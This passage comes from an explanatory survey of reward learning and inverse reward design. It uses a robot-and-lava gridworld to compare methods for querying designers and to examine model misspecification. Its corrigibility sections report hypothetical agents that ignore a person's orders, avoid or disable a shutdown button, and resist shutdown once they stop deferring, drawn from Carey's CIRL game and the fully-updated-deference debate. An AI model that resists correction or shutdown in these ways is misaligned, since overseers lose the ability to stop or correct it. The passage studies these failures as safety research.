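Here π(θ) is the probability that the person allows an action worth θ, and π′ is its slope, which is positive when the person is more likely to allow better actions. C is the event that the person overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. The robot does better by deferring when it is very uncertain and the person can tell good actions from bad. If Alice answered the question about lava at random, Rob would do 0.25 points worse by asking than by crossing without asking.

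Shah's argument works only if somebody can answer the agent's questions in time. If nobody can, an agent that maximises expected reward crosses the lava, and only built-in caution would stop it. Both approaches also need a candidate reward that penalises lava. If Rob's hypothesis space contained only r1 and r3, the shortcut would be better under both rewards, so he would have no reason to ask, and a worst-case planner would also cross.

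Acting well under this kind of uncertainty is also computationally hard. Researchers study it through assistance games, in which a person and an assistant share a goal that the assistant cannot observe. According to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025), researchers had explored these games only in simple settings, because solving them requires making intractable decisions under uncertainty and modelling users accurately. The paper presents the first scalable method and applies it in Minecraft. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al.) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version, in which the assistant sees only the person's actions. Worst-case planning at each time step is much simpler to run, since it needs only a sample of candidate rewards, a reference point and an ordinary planner.

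## Can adding designed situations and questions fill the gaps?

Rob cannot tell r1 from r2 because Alice has only judged his behaviour on maps without lava. She could design a map that contains lava, or Rob could ask her a question that separates the two. Researchers have extended inverse reward design in both directions. How much their results show about people depends on who played the designer in the experiments:

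| Method | New evidence | Who played the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-conquer | A separate proxy reward for each training environment | Groups of 30 and 60 online participants, who saw the path to aim for |
| Active inverse reward design | Choices among a few candidate rewards | A program that obeys the agent's own model of the designer |
| Assisted reward design | Proxy rewards for environments that the agent proposes | A program less reliable than the agent assumes, then 14 robotics experts |
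| Risk-averse batch active inverse reward design | Choices among candidate rewards, judged in deployment environments | A program that knows the true reward |

### A separate reward for each environment

Engineers usually write one reward and tune it until the robot behaves well in every training environment, but a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment. The agent then combines them:

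P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(proxy₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(proxyₙ | w, Mₙ)

Each M is an environment, and each factor is the probability that a designer with true weights w would write that proxy there.

Suppose Alice adds a second map, where the robot can cross four cells of dirt or take a shortcut across one cell of dirt and one of lava. She writes a second proxy, which sends the robot over the dirt. If she has two proxies to choose from, one for each route, and β is 1, a designer with r1 would choose this proxy with probability 0.05 and a designer with r2 with probability 0.88. Together, the two proxies she wrote leave the agent about 95% sure of r2. Alice did not have to think about lava when she wrote the first proxy, or about grass when she wrote the second.

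The formula assumes that Alice writes each proxy independently, given her true reward. If she carries a mistake from one map to the next, the agent counts it as new evidence each time.

Ratner and colleagues tested the method on a grid world with 30 participants and on a simulated robot arm with 60. The arm had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Participants used sliders to adjust the reward weights, either for all the environments together or for each one separately. Averaged over the two studies, tuning each environment separately took 51.4% less time and produced 69.8% less regret, which is the shortfall from the best achievable true reward, in environments outside the training set. Applying Bayesian inference to the jointly tuned rewards reduced their regret, but it was still higher than with separate tuning, so dividing up the task helped independently of the inference.

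In follow-up studies, separate rewards had a clear advantage when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. The advantage disappeared when each map contained all five, because the designer then faced the whole problem every time, and when each contained only two, because the trade-off was trivial either way. Maps that were harder for the designer also tended to be more informative for the agent. Participants spent longer on maps where few rewards would produce the desired path, but those maps led to lower regret because fewer wrong rewards fitted them.

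The researchers showed participants the path that a hidden true reward would produce and asked them to match it, so participants did not have to decide what they wanted. The researchers also chose the environments, so the studies do not test whether designers would think of the right ones. If an engineer has forgotten about lava, writing rewards for more maps without lava will not fix the omission.

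### Asking about second-best options

Mindermann and colleagues get more evidence from a single environment. In their example, Alice is designing a flight-booking assistant. She likes cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye (a flight with an overnight leg). Her first reward depends only on price, so the assistant picks a $6 flight. She would rather have the $7 nonstop, so she adds a penalty of 5 for stops. The assistant now picks the nonstop, and she considers the job done. But she has forgotten to penalise red-eyes, and the assistant later buys one she doesn't want.

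These flights would fit the example:

| Flight | True cost to Alice | Cost under her proxy |
|---|---|---|
| $6, one stop, overnight | 14 | 11 |
| $7, nonstop, overnight | 10 | 7 |
| $8, one stop, daytime | 13 | 13 |

Alice's proxy correctly ranks the $7 flight first but puts the other two in the wrong order. Basic inverse reward design learns only that the $7 flight comes first, so it cannot detect the error. The active version asks Alice to choose between two candidate rewards that both ignore stops, one that would pick the $6 flight and one that would pick the $8 flight. She chooses the second. Because both flights have a stop, the agent can infer that she would probably pay $2 more to avoid flying overnight.

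The agent chooses the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average over r of H(answer | r)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the average runs over the agent's current belief about the true reward r. The first term is high when the agent can't predict Alice's answer. The second term subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew her true reward, so that the agent doesn't waste questions on options she would be guessing between.

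In some questions, Alice picks from a small set of rewards. In others, she sets the weights of one to three features while the agent holds the rest fixed.

Mindermann and colleagues ran 20 queries per experiment on two tasks. In one, the agent chose among 100 flights, each described by 20 features. In the other, it moved around a ten-by-ten grid and had to learn which of 20 objects to approach or avoid. After as few as five queries, even small questions chosen at random led to lower regret in new environments than the basic method did. Questions chosen by information gain did much better than random ones and often recovered the true reward completely. Small questions did worse at the start, when a designer choosing from the full set of rewards conveys more information.

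A program, rather than a person, answered all of these questions. It used the exponential choice rule with β = 0.5, and the agent assumed the same rule and β. The results show that the method works when its model of the designer is exactly right. Mindermann and colleagues suggest that people may choose more accurately from a small set than a large one, but they leave testing this to future user studies.

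The agent could infer Alice's preference about red-eyes because its training environment contained them. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot infer the weight of a feature absent from training, such as lava. The agent needs a different environment to infer that weight.

### Letting the agent propose the environments

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, start from the way engineers already work. An engineer writes a reward, eventually meets a case where it fails, and revises it. Their agent looks for such cases in advance. After each revision it samples environments from a simulator and proposes the one with the highest value of

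f(M) = H(w) − E[H(w | the designer's next proxy, written with M included)]

This is how much the agent expects its uncertainty about the true weights to fall. Suppose r1 and r2 are the only candidates left and are equally likely. Any map without lava then scores zero. The map with a dirt route and a lava shortcut scores about 0.6 bits, and one bit would be enough to determine which candidate is correct. Rob would therefore propose the lava map if his simulator can generate it.

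He and Dragan used a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road, with two other vehicles and two traffic cones in the way. The development set contained about 274,000 arrangements. They compared their rule with proposing arrangements at random and with proposing the hardest-looking ones, where the obstacles were closest to the car.

In tests with simulated designers, their rule produced lower regret than either alternative. These designers also followed the exponential rule, but with a β of at most 0.1. The agent assumed a β of 1 and so greatly overestimated their reliability, which makes this a harder test than the one Mindermann and colleagues ran.

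The 14 robotics experts wrote rewards for the driving they themselves preferred. The study had four rounds of design for each combination of three ways of choosing environments and three random starting settings, for a total of 36 reward designs. Since nobody knew the experts' true rewards, the researchers counted violations of seven criteria, including collisions, speeding and leaving the road. The rewards developed with the agent's proposals caused the fewest violations on average. The experts' ratings also indicated that the agent found edge cases better than the difficulty ranking did. In some of the proposed scenes, the car narrowly missed another vehicle, which violated none of the seven criteria but is something no expert would want. This is the best evidence from any of the four methods about people's own preferences, though the group was small and came entirely from He and Dragan's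 own institution.

The simulator varied only the starting positions of the vehicles and cones, so it could generate a rare arrangement of them but never a wet road or a pedestrian. He and Dragan warn that the robot will still face unanticipated failures if deployment differs drastically from anything in the development set.

An agent can also choose an environment and a question together. In *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the agent searches for the environment and pair of paths that would be most informative, then asks a person which path is better. The method was tested with 25 people, who answered six questions per task. On a tabletop task, the median correlation between the learned reward and the true one was 0.97, compared with 0.75 for random paths in random environments, but the difference was not statistically significant. On a delivery task, the figures were 0.78 and 0.57,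 and the difference was significant. Because the instructions told participants what to prefer, such as keeping a coffee cup away from electronics, the study measures how well people can convey a given preference. It does not test whether the method uncovers a preference they had forgotten to mention.

### Learning from environments met in deployment

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a way to use environments that no designer or simulator had to imagine. The agent stores the environments it encounters in deployment until it has a batch of them. It then looks for the question with the highest information gain across the whole batch, and updates its belief on one environment at a time:

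new P(w) ∝ old P(w) × P(answer | w, M)

The belief after one environment becomes the starting belief for the next. The agent plans cautiously, either by taking the worst reward among sampled candidates or by subtracting a penalty for their variance.

In simulations on 12-by-12 grids, the agent came close to optimal performance after about 30 belief updates. The version with a single training environment needed about 50 queries and never quite reached the optimum. However, the program answered each question separately for every environment in the batch, so two questions about ten environments required 20 answers, and a person would have to make as many judgments. The program computed its answers from the true reward, so these results don't show how well people would do at answering the questions.

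One of the simulations is directly relevant to the lava example. Each new batch introduced features that had been zero in every earlier environment. The agent still learned the true reward in about 40 updates, and the cautious planner's paths had about half the reward variance of those from a planner that used average rewards. But the reward function already had a weight for each of these features before they appeared, so the agent only had to learn the value of each weight.

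Learning in deployment also means that Rob encounters lava before being told about it. Until the batch is full and Alice has answered, only the cautious planner, which has all the weaknesses of worst-case planning, keeps Rob off the lava. In the simulations, the cautious planner earned less reward than the averaging one while Rob was still uncertain.

### When does an inferred reward transfer?

A reward that explains good behaviour in one environment may fail in another. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that this can happen even with unlimited demonstrations if they all come from one fixed environment. It proposes selecting informative environments for the demonstrator. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove how much selecting environments can achieve. They work with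 demonstrations instead of proxy rewards, but demonstrations leave the same gap.

In their setting, the environments share one true reward and differ in their dynamics, meaning where the agent starts and what each action leads to. For each environment P, they compute an information matrix H_P. It measures how much the best behaviour in P would change if the true reward changed slightly in a given direction. On a map where Rob can't reach any lava, changing the lava weight has no effect on the best behaviour, so H_P is zero in that direction. Adding up the matrices for the environments used so far gives Hₖ, and the agent next chooses the environment with the largest value of

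gₖ(P) = ‖Hₖ^(−1/2) H_P Hₖ^(−1/2)‖

This is large when P is informative about something the earlier environments revealed little about. The agent needs a reasonable estimate of the reward before it can calculate this, so it first goes through all the environments in turn.

After that warm-up, the worst shortfall across the available environments falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. The rate does not depend on how many environments there are, so redundant ones do little harm. In an environment outside the set, the bound has two parts:

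shortfall ≲ (a term that shrinks with more demonstrations) + (a constant) × g⊥(P)

The quantity g⊥(P) measures how much the best behaviour in P depends on aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. It is zero if the available environments cover everything that matters in P. Otherwise, more demonstrations in the same environments cannot reduce it, so only a wider set of environments helps Rob with lava.

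In one experiment, Villin and colleagues generated sets of 100 random mazes with three goals of different value. An agent that chose its mazes, without the warm-up, did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that went through the mazes in turn did after 100. It often chose mazes in which no goal was reachable. The simulated expert wandered evenly around these mazes, which showed that the cells without goals all had the same value. A situation can therefore be informative even if nobody could succeed in it.

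In another experiment, agents trained on ten varied environments were tested on 1,000 new ones. After 100 demonstrations, the worst shortfall was 0.126 with active selection of environments, 0.196 when the environments were taken in turn, and 0.244 when all the demonstrations came from one environment. The experts in these experiments were programs that followed the choice rule the agent assumed.

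Villin and colleagues also analyse an expert who does not fit the model, for example because they are slightly mistaken about the objective or behave more randomly than the agent assumes. They assume that a single reward, close to the true one, fits the expert's behaviour in every environment. The agent then learns that nearby reward, and the bound on its shortfall gains a term equal to the largest loss that the expert's own behaviour causes in the training environments. More demonstrations do not remove this term. If the only problem is that the agent has misjudged how random the expert is, the bound on the term grows with the square of the error, so an error of 20% allows four times as much bias as one of 10%. Adding environments can fill gaps in what the expert has shown, but if the expert makes the same mistake in all of them, the agent will learn that mistake more precisely.

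### Factors that neither designer nor agent represents

All these methods start with a set of features. Villin et al. and Tung et al. assume the agent knows the features and is uncertain only about their weights. If no feature distinguishes lava from dirt, every candidate reward treats the two alike and predicts the same answer to any question about them. Such a question has zero expected information gain, so an agent that follows the selection rules has no reason to ask it.

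Some recent work helps when the feature is on the agent's list but the person has neglected it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use the variation between demonstrations to find such features. If a person cares about a feature and has demonstrated it properly, its value stays similar across demonstrations. When the value varies widely, the robot explains in plain language that it is uncertain about the feature and asks for demonstrations that address it. In simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm, this recovered the reward better than random questions did. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on this kind of detection and still needs a list of candidate features, but a language model can generate the list from a description of the task. Such a model might well list hazards that Alice forgot.

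A person can also know about a factor that is missing from the robot's features. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), someone corrects a robot arm to keep it away from a laptop, but the robot has no feature for distance from laptops. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes a test for such gaps. The robot estimates β, which measures how well its features explain the person's input. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the robot concludes that its features are inadequate and asks the person to teach it a new one. The person then guides the arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak. A low β could also mean that the person is clumsy, so the test can report a missing feature when there is none. The test also needs someone to react to the missing factor, so it can't reveal that the robot lacks a feature for lava if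 the training map contains no lava.

If Alice has not thought of lava and Rob has no feature for it, the best hope is that they come across some and she recognises it. The method of He and Dragan allows for this. When a designer sees a failure and adds a feature, the agent recalculates its belief from all the earlier proxies with the new feature included. If the feature was present in earlier environments but nobody had named it, the proxies from those environments now count as evidence about it.

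Rob may not need a concept of lava to get that far. An agent like the one in Lavaland that worked from raw observations could stop when its candidate rewards differ on a sensor reading and show Alice the scene. This would work for lava, which Alice would recognise on sight, but not for an odourless gas that she could neither detect nor think to ask about. Her answers would be the same whether or not the gas was there, so no set of designed situations could reveal through her answers that it mattered.

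## What must be true for the inference to work?

More maps and more questions give Rob more evidence about what Alice wants, but he still needs a model of Alice to interpret it. When he applies Bayes' rule, any mistake in that model carries through to his conclusions. The path example is small enough to show how each kind of mistake affects them.

### The designer did well in training

Suppose Alice's true reward is r3, so she would rather have the robot on the grass, but she chooses between her two proxies by tossing a coin. She gets (−1, −3, 0), which sends the robot along path A. Rob assumes β = 1, repeats the earlier calculation and becomes about 99.95% sure that r3 is false. With β = 0, the correct value for a coin toss, he would have given each candidate a probability of one third. If the coin had landed the other way, he would have given r3 a probability of 91% and been right by luck.

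Rob can protect himself by allowing for a careless designer. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that Alice tossed a coin and a 90% chance that β is 1, he gives r3 a probability of 2.7% after seeing the proxy, instead of 0.05%. This is worth planning for because Booth and colleagues found that about half of their experts wrote faulty rewards for a simple task.

### The agent knows which situations the designer had in mind

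Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the agent the training environment as part of the problem, but in practice a simulator may contain things the engineer never looked at, such as the lagoon in the boat-racing game.

Suppose Alice tried out (−1, −3, 0) on the map with only paths A and B, but Rob believes the map also had path C, the shortcut across one cell of dirt and one of lava. Rob calculates that her proxy would have sent the robot along C. He concludes that she saw it cross the lava and was satisfied, when in fact she expressed no view on lava. If he thinks she could also have written a proxy leading to A and another leading to B, he gives r2 a probability of about 6%, instead of the 50% he would give it with the correct map.

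The opposite mistake does less harm here. If Alice did consider lava but Rob doesn't know that, he ignores some evidence and stays more uncertain than he needs to be. He could also assign probabilities to several possible training maps, but he would have to work out the robot's behaviour on each of them.

### The designer predicted the agent's behaviour correctly

The formula evaluates a proxy by the behaviour Alice expected it to produce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume she expects the robot to be approximately optimal, taking each path with a probability proportional to the exponential of its proxy reward.

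But suppose Alice is used to planners that minimise cost, and thinks Rob's planner does the same. Her true reward is r3, so she wants path B. She writes the proxy (−1, −3, 0), which scores A at −4 and B at −7, because a planner that minimised the score would take B. But Rob's planner maximises the score, so he calculates that the proxy leads to A and rejects r3 as firmly as he did after the coin toss. If he had known what Alice expected, he would have given r3 a probability of 91%.

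A single trial run would have exposed this mistake, so the assumption is safest when the designer has watched the robot act, not just predicted what it would do. The assumption is riskier when a new agent is given a reward written for an older one. For example, Sorg and colleagues' short-sighted foragers had a reward that included a bonus for neglected actions. If a far-sighted agent were given that reward and assumed its designer had expected a far-sighted agent, it could mistake the bonus for something the designer valued.

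### Errors are independent

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use one simple model of designers' errors. They acknowledge that it implicitly treats errors as independent, and they leave systematic biases to future work. Under that assumption, if Alice copies her coin-toss proxy to a second map with the same two routes, the odds against r3 rise from about 2,000:1 to about 2,000,000:1, although she has made only one decision.

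Lowering β slows this down but does not correct it, because a low β allows for random mistakes, not mistakes that all go in the same direction.

### The hypothesis space contains the true reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method will not perform well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. For example, they say that if a Lavaland robot represents each terrain by the red, green and blue values of its colour, its hypothesis space is unlikely to contain a good approximation of the true reward.

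On their maps, lava is red, grass is green and the target is yellow. Pure yellow is the sum of pure red and pure green, so a linear reward must assign the target the sum of the values it assigns lava and grass. If it penalises both, it must penalise the target more than either. No correct weights exist, so no evidence could lead Rob to them.

Bayes' rule still assigns probabilities that add up to one, but only to wrong candidates. As evidence accumulates, it tends to favour the candidate that fits least badly, so Rob can become very confident in a reward that is far from what Alice wants.

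### How much error can reward inference tolerate?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which mistakes about people are harmless. They call a function f that takes a reward and returns the behaviour it would produce a behavioural model. The agent believes f, but the person really follows another function, g. With unlimited data, the agent settles on a reward R for which f(R) = g(R*), where R* is the true reward. The model f is robust to misspecification with g if it meets four conditions:

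- Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, so the agent's answer is as good as the truth.
- If the person did follow f, the agent would also learn an equivalent reward.
- f can explain every behaviour that g can produce.
- f and g are different.

The definition leaves open what counts as equivalent. Under a weak standard, two rewards are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies. Under a strong one, they must rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate apply both standards to the three most common behavioural models:

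| What the agent assumes about the person | Errors tolerated if the optimal policies must be right | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None | None, and the method fails even if the assumption is true |
| Takes better actions exponentially more often (Boltzmann rationality) | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
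| Trades reward against acting unpredictably (maximum causal entropy) | A set with no simple description | A wrong weight on unpredictability |

Boltzmann rationality is the exponential rule of inverse reward design, applied to a person's actions instead of their proxies. The same reasoning explains why a wrong β can be harmless. Suppose Alice's true reward is r1 and her β is 2, but Rob assumes it is 1. If he watched her choose many times, he would see her pick the proxy for A 99.8% of the time and infer that A is 6 points better than B, when it is 3 points better. He exaggerates the difference but gets the order right. This reasoning doesn't cover Alice's coin toss, because someone who tosses a coin doesn't choose the best option most often.

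None of the three models is robust to errors in the discount rate, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one, or in the dynamics of the environment. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1. At 0.5, the rewards are nearly unrelated. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount rate or the dynamics are even slightly wrong, none of the models can guarantee a distance below 0.5. This disproves, for the worst case, their 2022 presumption that an almost correct discount rate would still give a similar ranking of policies.

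The discount result depends on potential shaping, which adds reward when the agent enters a state and subtracts reward when it leaves, with the amounts set to cancel after discounting. This cancellation means that shaping doesn't affect which behaviour is best, so the size of the amounts can't be inferred from behaviour. If the agent uses a slightly different discount rate, a small fraction of each amount is left over, and when the amounts are large enough, this remainder can outweigh everything else in the reward.

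Small errors in the observed behaviour can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose Alice's weights are a hundredth of those in r1, or (−0.01, −0.03, 0). With β = 1, she picks the proxy for path A 50.75% of the time, compared with 49.25% if her weights were the opposite. Someone who misjudged these frequencies by two percentage points could infer the opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous behavioural model has this problem when the set of possible rewards is broad enough.

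These are worst-case results, and the 2022 paper explains how an agent might avoid some of them. The results about discounting and dynamics may not hold when the agent considers only a restricted set of rewards, such as those that reward a single transition. If there is a 95% chance that the true reward is in a set where the model is robust, and the algorithm searches that set, it finds an equivalent reward with a probability of at least 95%. Rob would again have to rely on his prior to do this. He also needs his answer to hold on new maps, and Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models can guarantee this when the dynamics change, even if the model of the person is correct.

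Rob's belief in a nonexistent path C is an error about the choice set, the options the agent thinks the person had. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman and colleagues (2020) found such errors can be catastrophic.

The review also cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that an agent cannot learn both a reward and a behavioural model from one data set just by preferring the simplest combination. In the path example, a designer with weights (1, 3, 0) and β = −1, who tends to choose what she likes least, would write each proxy exactly as often as a designer with r1 and β = 1. The formula uses only the product of β and the weights, so an agent could not tell these two designers apart however many proxies it saw.

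Joar Skalse argues in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* that a complete account of how behaviour depends on preferences would amount to knowing how to build artificial general intelligence, so models of people will always be somewhat wrong. Inverse reinforcement learning may be feasible if modest errors in these models cause only modest errors in the inferred reward. Otherwise, Skalse thinks researchers should probably give up on it.

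### Will a mistaken agent still accept correction?

According to *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the source of the model described earlier, the robot defers because it knows its estimate of the reward may be wrong. But the robot can be unsure about one part of the reward and mistaken about another.

Carey (2017) shows this with a game in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a form of assistance game. The person's reward depends on a number θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and which only the person knows. The agent can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which either gains 2 points or loses 50. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the agent values the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

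A faulty agent takes the risky action regardless of the person's advice, because it expects at least 2 points for either value of θ. The person loses 50 points this way in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 points per game. No outcome is worth more than 2 points, so no strategy gives the person a positive average.

Adding a shutdown button does not help if the agent decides whether to obey it, because a faulty agent expects to gain more by carrying on. If engineers hard-code the agent to obey, the person can order the safe action and press the button if the agent disobeys, which yields an average of 0.9 points. But the agent might then find a route that avoids the state in which the button works. Carey considers two ways of preventing this:

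- **A large reward for shutting down.** An agent with the correct reward function also shuts down, so the person gains nothing from it.
- **A reward equal to what the agent expected from carrying on.** This works if the detour around the button costs the agent a little. It fails if the agent gains anything from the detour, for example by reusing the button's hardware.

Rob could ignore Alice for the same reason. If his hypothesis space contains only r1 and r3, he prefers the lava shortcut under both, so when Alice tells him to take the detour, he treats her order as a mistake. The mistake is less surprising under r1, where it loses 3 points instead of 9, so the order makes him more confident in r1, and he still drives into the lava.

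The earlier theorems about deferring to people do not rule this out because, as Carey points out, they assume the agent has a correct posterior over the person's reward.

Checking the agent's predictions may not reveal the fault either. Carey discusses an agent that obeys the person for a while and then acts on its own judgment only if it has been predicting the person's choices accurately. If the agent's model treats two different actions as one, it can predict the person perfectly and then always perform the worse of the two. If the better action was shutting down, the agent would never shut down. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify, that works even when the prior, the reward and the list of actions are wrong, and that the agent has no incentive to remove.

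*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a related impossibility result for environments in which an agent can switch itself off or replace its own future rewards with a high constant. Soares and colleagues proposed five criteria in 2015 for agents that accept correction, and an agent that maximises a single reward function cannot meet all five in every such environment. The paper's solution is to rank separate rewards in strict order of priority, so that the task reward affects only the choice among options that the safety rewards permit.

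Rohin Shah accepts that a misspecified hypothesis space is likely and would lead to bad behaviour, but describes the problem differently from Carey. If the space contains the true reward and gives it enough weight, a capable agent should treat an attempt to shut it down as strong evidence that it is doing something bad, and stop. It might still disable its off switch, but only because it could work out what people want better than they could tell it. In Shah's view, engineers want a working off switch in case the hypothesis space is wrong, and uncertainty about the reward is not enough to provide one.

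### When the agent has nothing left to learn

An agent that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned everything it can. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. A commenter on *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* agrees that uncertainty about the reward matters only while the agent can still learn more about it.

In the standard example, a powerful agent considers three possible rewards, none of which is the true one. It expects to do better under each by staying on, since it can gather evidence faster than people can, so it resists being shut down.

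Ivan Vendrov thinks the example confuses two problems. It gives the true reward a probability of zero, which is a mistake in the prior, and anyone who favours reward uncertainty would agree that the true reward must have a probability above zero. If it does, either the agent is right that shutting down would be worse for people, in which case no harm is done, or it is making an error that a more capable agent would be less likely to make. Vendrov admits that competition could favour agents that act effectively over agents with accurate beliefs. He also says he is not arguing for reward uncertainty, which may have other serious problems.

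The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that many people who raise the objection already expect the prior to be wrong, so they will not accept an argument that sets this problem aside. They hope an agent's willingness to accept correction can provide safety even if nobody solves value learning. Fully updated deference shows that uncertainty alone cannot do this, because an agent that has finished learning is only as good as the method it learned by. Another commenter pointed out that if an agent's values are wrong, the resulting errors are not errors by its own standards, so greater capability would not remove them.

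Christiano and Vendrov disagree less than this suggests. Christiano thinks reward uncertainty could still be useful for a while, if cognitive science keeps improving people's models of human values as AI advances. He attributes this hope to Stuart Russell, a co-author of the inverse reward design paper. Vendrov broadly shares it and suggests their remaining disagreement may be about how best to explain the problem. So Rob's reasons for listening to Alice will last only as long as his uncertainty, and if r2 is missing from his hypothesis space, they may not apply to lava at all.

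### Is there a true reward to infer?

All of these arguments depend on Alice having a true reward, even if Rob never finds it. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before moving to the company Aligned AI, disputes this in *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known*. He argues that people have a collection of partial models, each with clear preferences, and that their concepts have a firm meaning only in standard situations. In his view, people or an AI would have to construct a true reward from these pieces.

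He gives the example of an AI that asks someone what they really want. The person says money, and confirms this when asked. If the AI assumes that people know their true reward, it accepts the answer and sets out to maximise money. If it assumes that people have only a partial model of it, it keeps testing the answer, perhaps by asking whether the person would still want the money if they could not buy anything with it and everyone despised them.

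Armstrong calls the underlying problem model splintering. It occurs when the concepts someone used to define a goal break down as their model of the world changes. His formal version describes a model by its features, the environments it applies to, and the probabilities that link the features. When an agent adds features to its model, it must extend its reward to cover them without changing the reward in any old environment. The reward splinters if several natural extensions meet this condition but disagree in new environments.

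Suppose an agent has seen only red, smooth cubes and blue, furry eggs, and its reward counts red objects. Counting smooth objects or cubes would have given the same totals, but these rules give different results when a red, furry cube turns up. Mathematically, this resembles the tie between r1 and r2, and Armstrong describes his approach as very similar to inverse reward design. But inverse reward design treats the tie as ignorance about which reward is true, while Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't fully expressed from preferences that are undefined. More feedback can settle only the first kind.

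Lava belongs to the first kind, because Alice would have penalised it if she had thought of it. Armstrong's example of the second kind is happiness. Happy people today usually also have friends, good health, some freedom and a continuous sense of who they are. If a future technology separated these, would someone without a continuous sense of who they are be happy? Armstrong thinks the question has no answer yet, and that people will have to choose one.

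If he is right, an agent using inverse reward design would still assign probabilities to the candidate rewards in such a case, even though none of them would be true. It would also treat Alice's answer to a question as evidence of a preference she already had, when she may have formed it in response to the question. The objection has little force in familiar surroundings, but in very unfamiliar ones it is another reason not to read too much into a human design, since Alice may have no settled values for the design to reveal.

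In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on AXRP, a podcast about risks from AI, Armstrong says that human value has no true essence to discover, but he thinks moral concepts can still be extended successfully. His example is the principle that all men are created equal, which eventually led to votes for women, though its writers had not intended this. He thinks that whether an AI can extend concepts in this way is mainly a question for experiments.

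### Extending concepts to new situations

Armstrong proposes concept extrapolation as a remedy. The agent watches for signs that its reward has splintered, generates several candidate extensions, and then asks people about them or acts cautiously, becoming more cautious as the reward splinters further. He also wants the agent to compare each new model directly with the one in which it was trained, because a series of extensions that each look natural can still hide an ambiguity in the original reward.

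A cautious agent could combine the candidates instead of planning for the worst one. Armstrong suggests, for instance, taking the logarithm of each candidate's value and adding the results. Logarithms give diminishing returns, so the agent does better by partly satisfying every candidate than by maximising one and neglecting the others. He says that nobody knows the ideal balance between liberty and freedom from pain, but that many different balances would produce very good worlds.

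Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objects that some candidate extensions leave no room for compromise. If he wants a high bank balance now, one extension is that he always will, and another is that he will want a low balance once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. Both fit everything he has done so far, but after that point they are exact opposites. Armstrong concedes that the method does not really work for directly opposed values and calls it a placeholder. He would ignore a reversal unless something in the person's behaviour hinted at it. This is sensible for bank balances, but the agent then needs a way to judge which changes are relevant, and Armstrong acknowledges that people currently use their own judgment for this.

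Armstrong's group has tried the idea on images of faces. In training, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad", so a classifier could learn to use either the expression or the word. When the two conflict in new images, the classifier should detect this and produce both rules as candidates.

A simpler task shows how the agent can discover which features matter. The training images contain a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but each curve in a digit could also be a feature. If many of the new, unlabelled images show a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between the upper and lower digits. If they mix the left and right halves of digits, the useful distinction is between those halves. An agent can therefore use unlabelled data to find where its reward has become ambiguous,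 but not to learn which way of extending the reward people would prefer.

Shah responded favourably to Armstrong's account of splintering. He considers ambiguity in unfamiliar situations fundamental to AI alignment and thinks the idea could be useful to researchers who want a more formal approach. Another researcher was more doubtful about the link between splintering and unfamiliar situations. A classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs will misclassify a white cat, even though its model has not changed. This researcher also warned that no measure of uncertainty will detect every dangerous situation in advance. Armstrong replied that he thinks of detection as a matter of degree and is more interested in how an agent should proceed once it suspects a problem.

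While discussing a different proposal, Shah raised a broader reservation about research on how agents should reason about uncertain values. He argued that even if researchers knew how an agent should reason, they would not know how to build one that reasons that way efficiently, especially with neural networks. Armstrong's image experiments address a small part of this concern because they train neural networks with fairly standard methods, but those networks classify pictures rather than plan actions.

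## How often do human designs go wrong, and can the inference survive it?

The best evidence on whether designers write rewards that work well in training comes from watching experts write them.

### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

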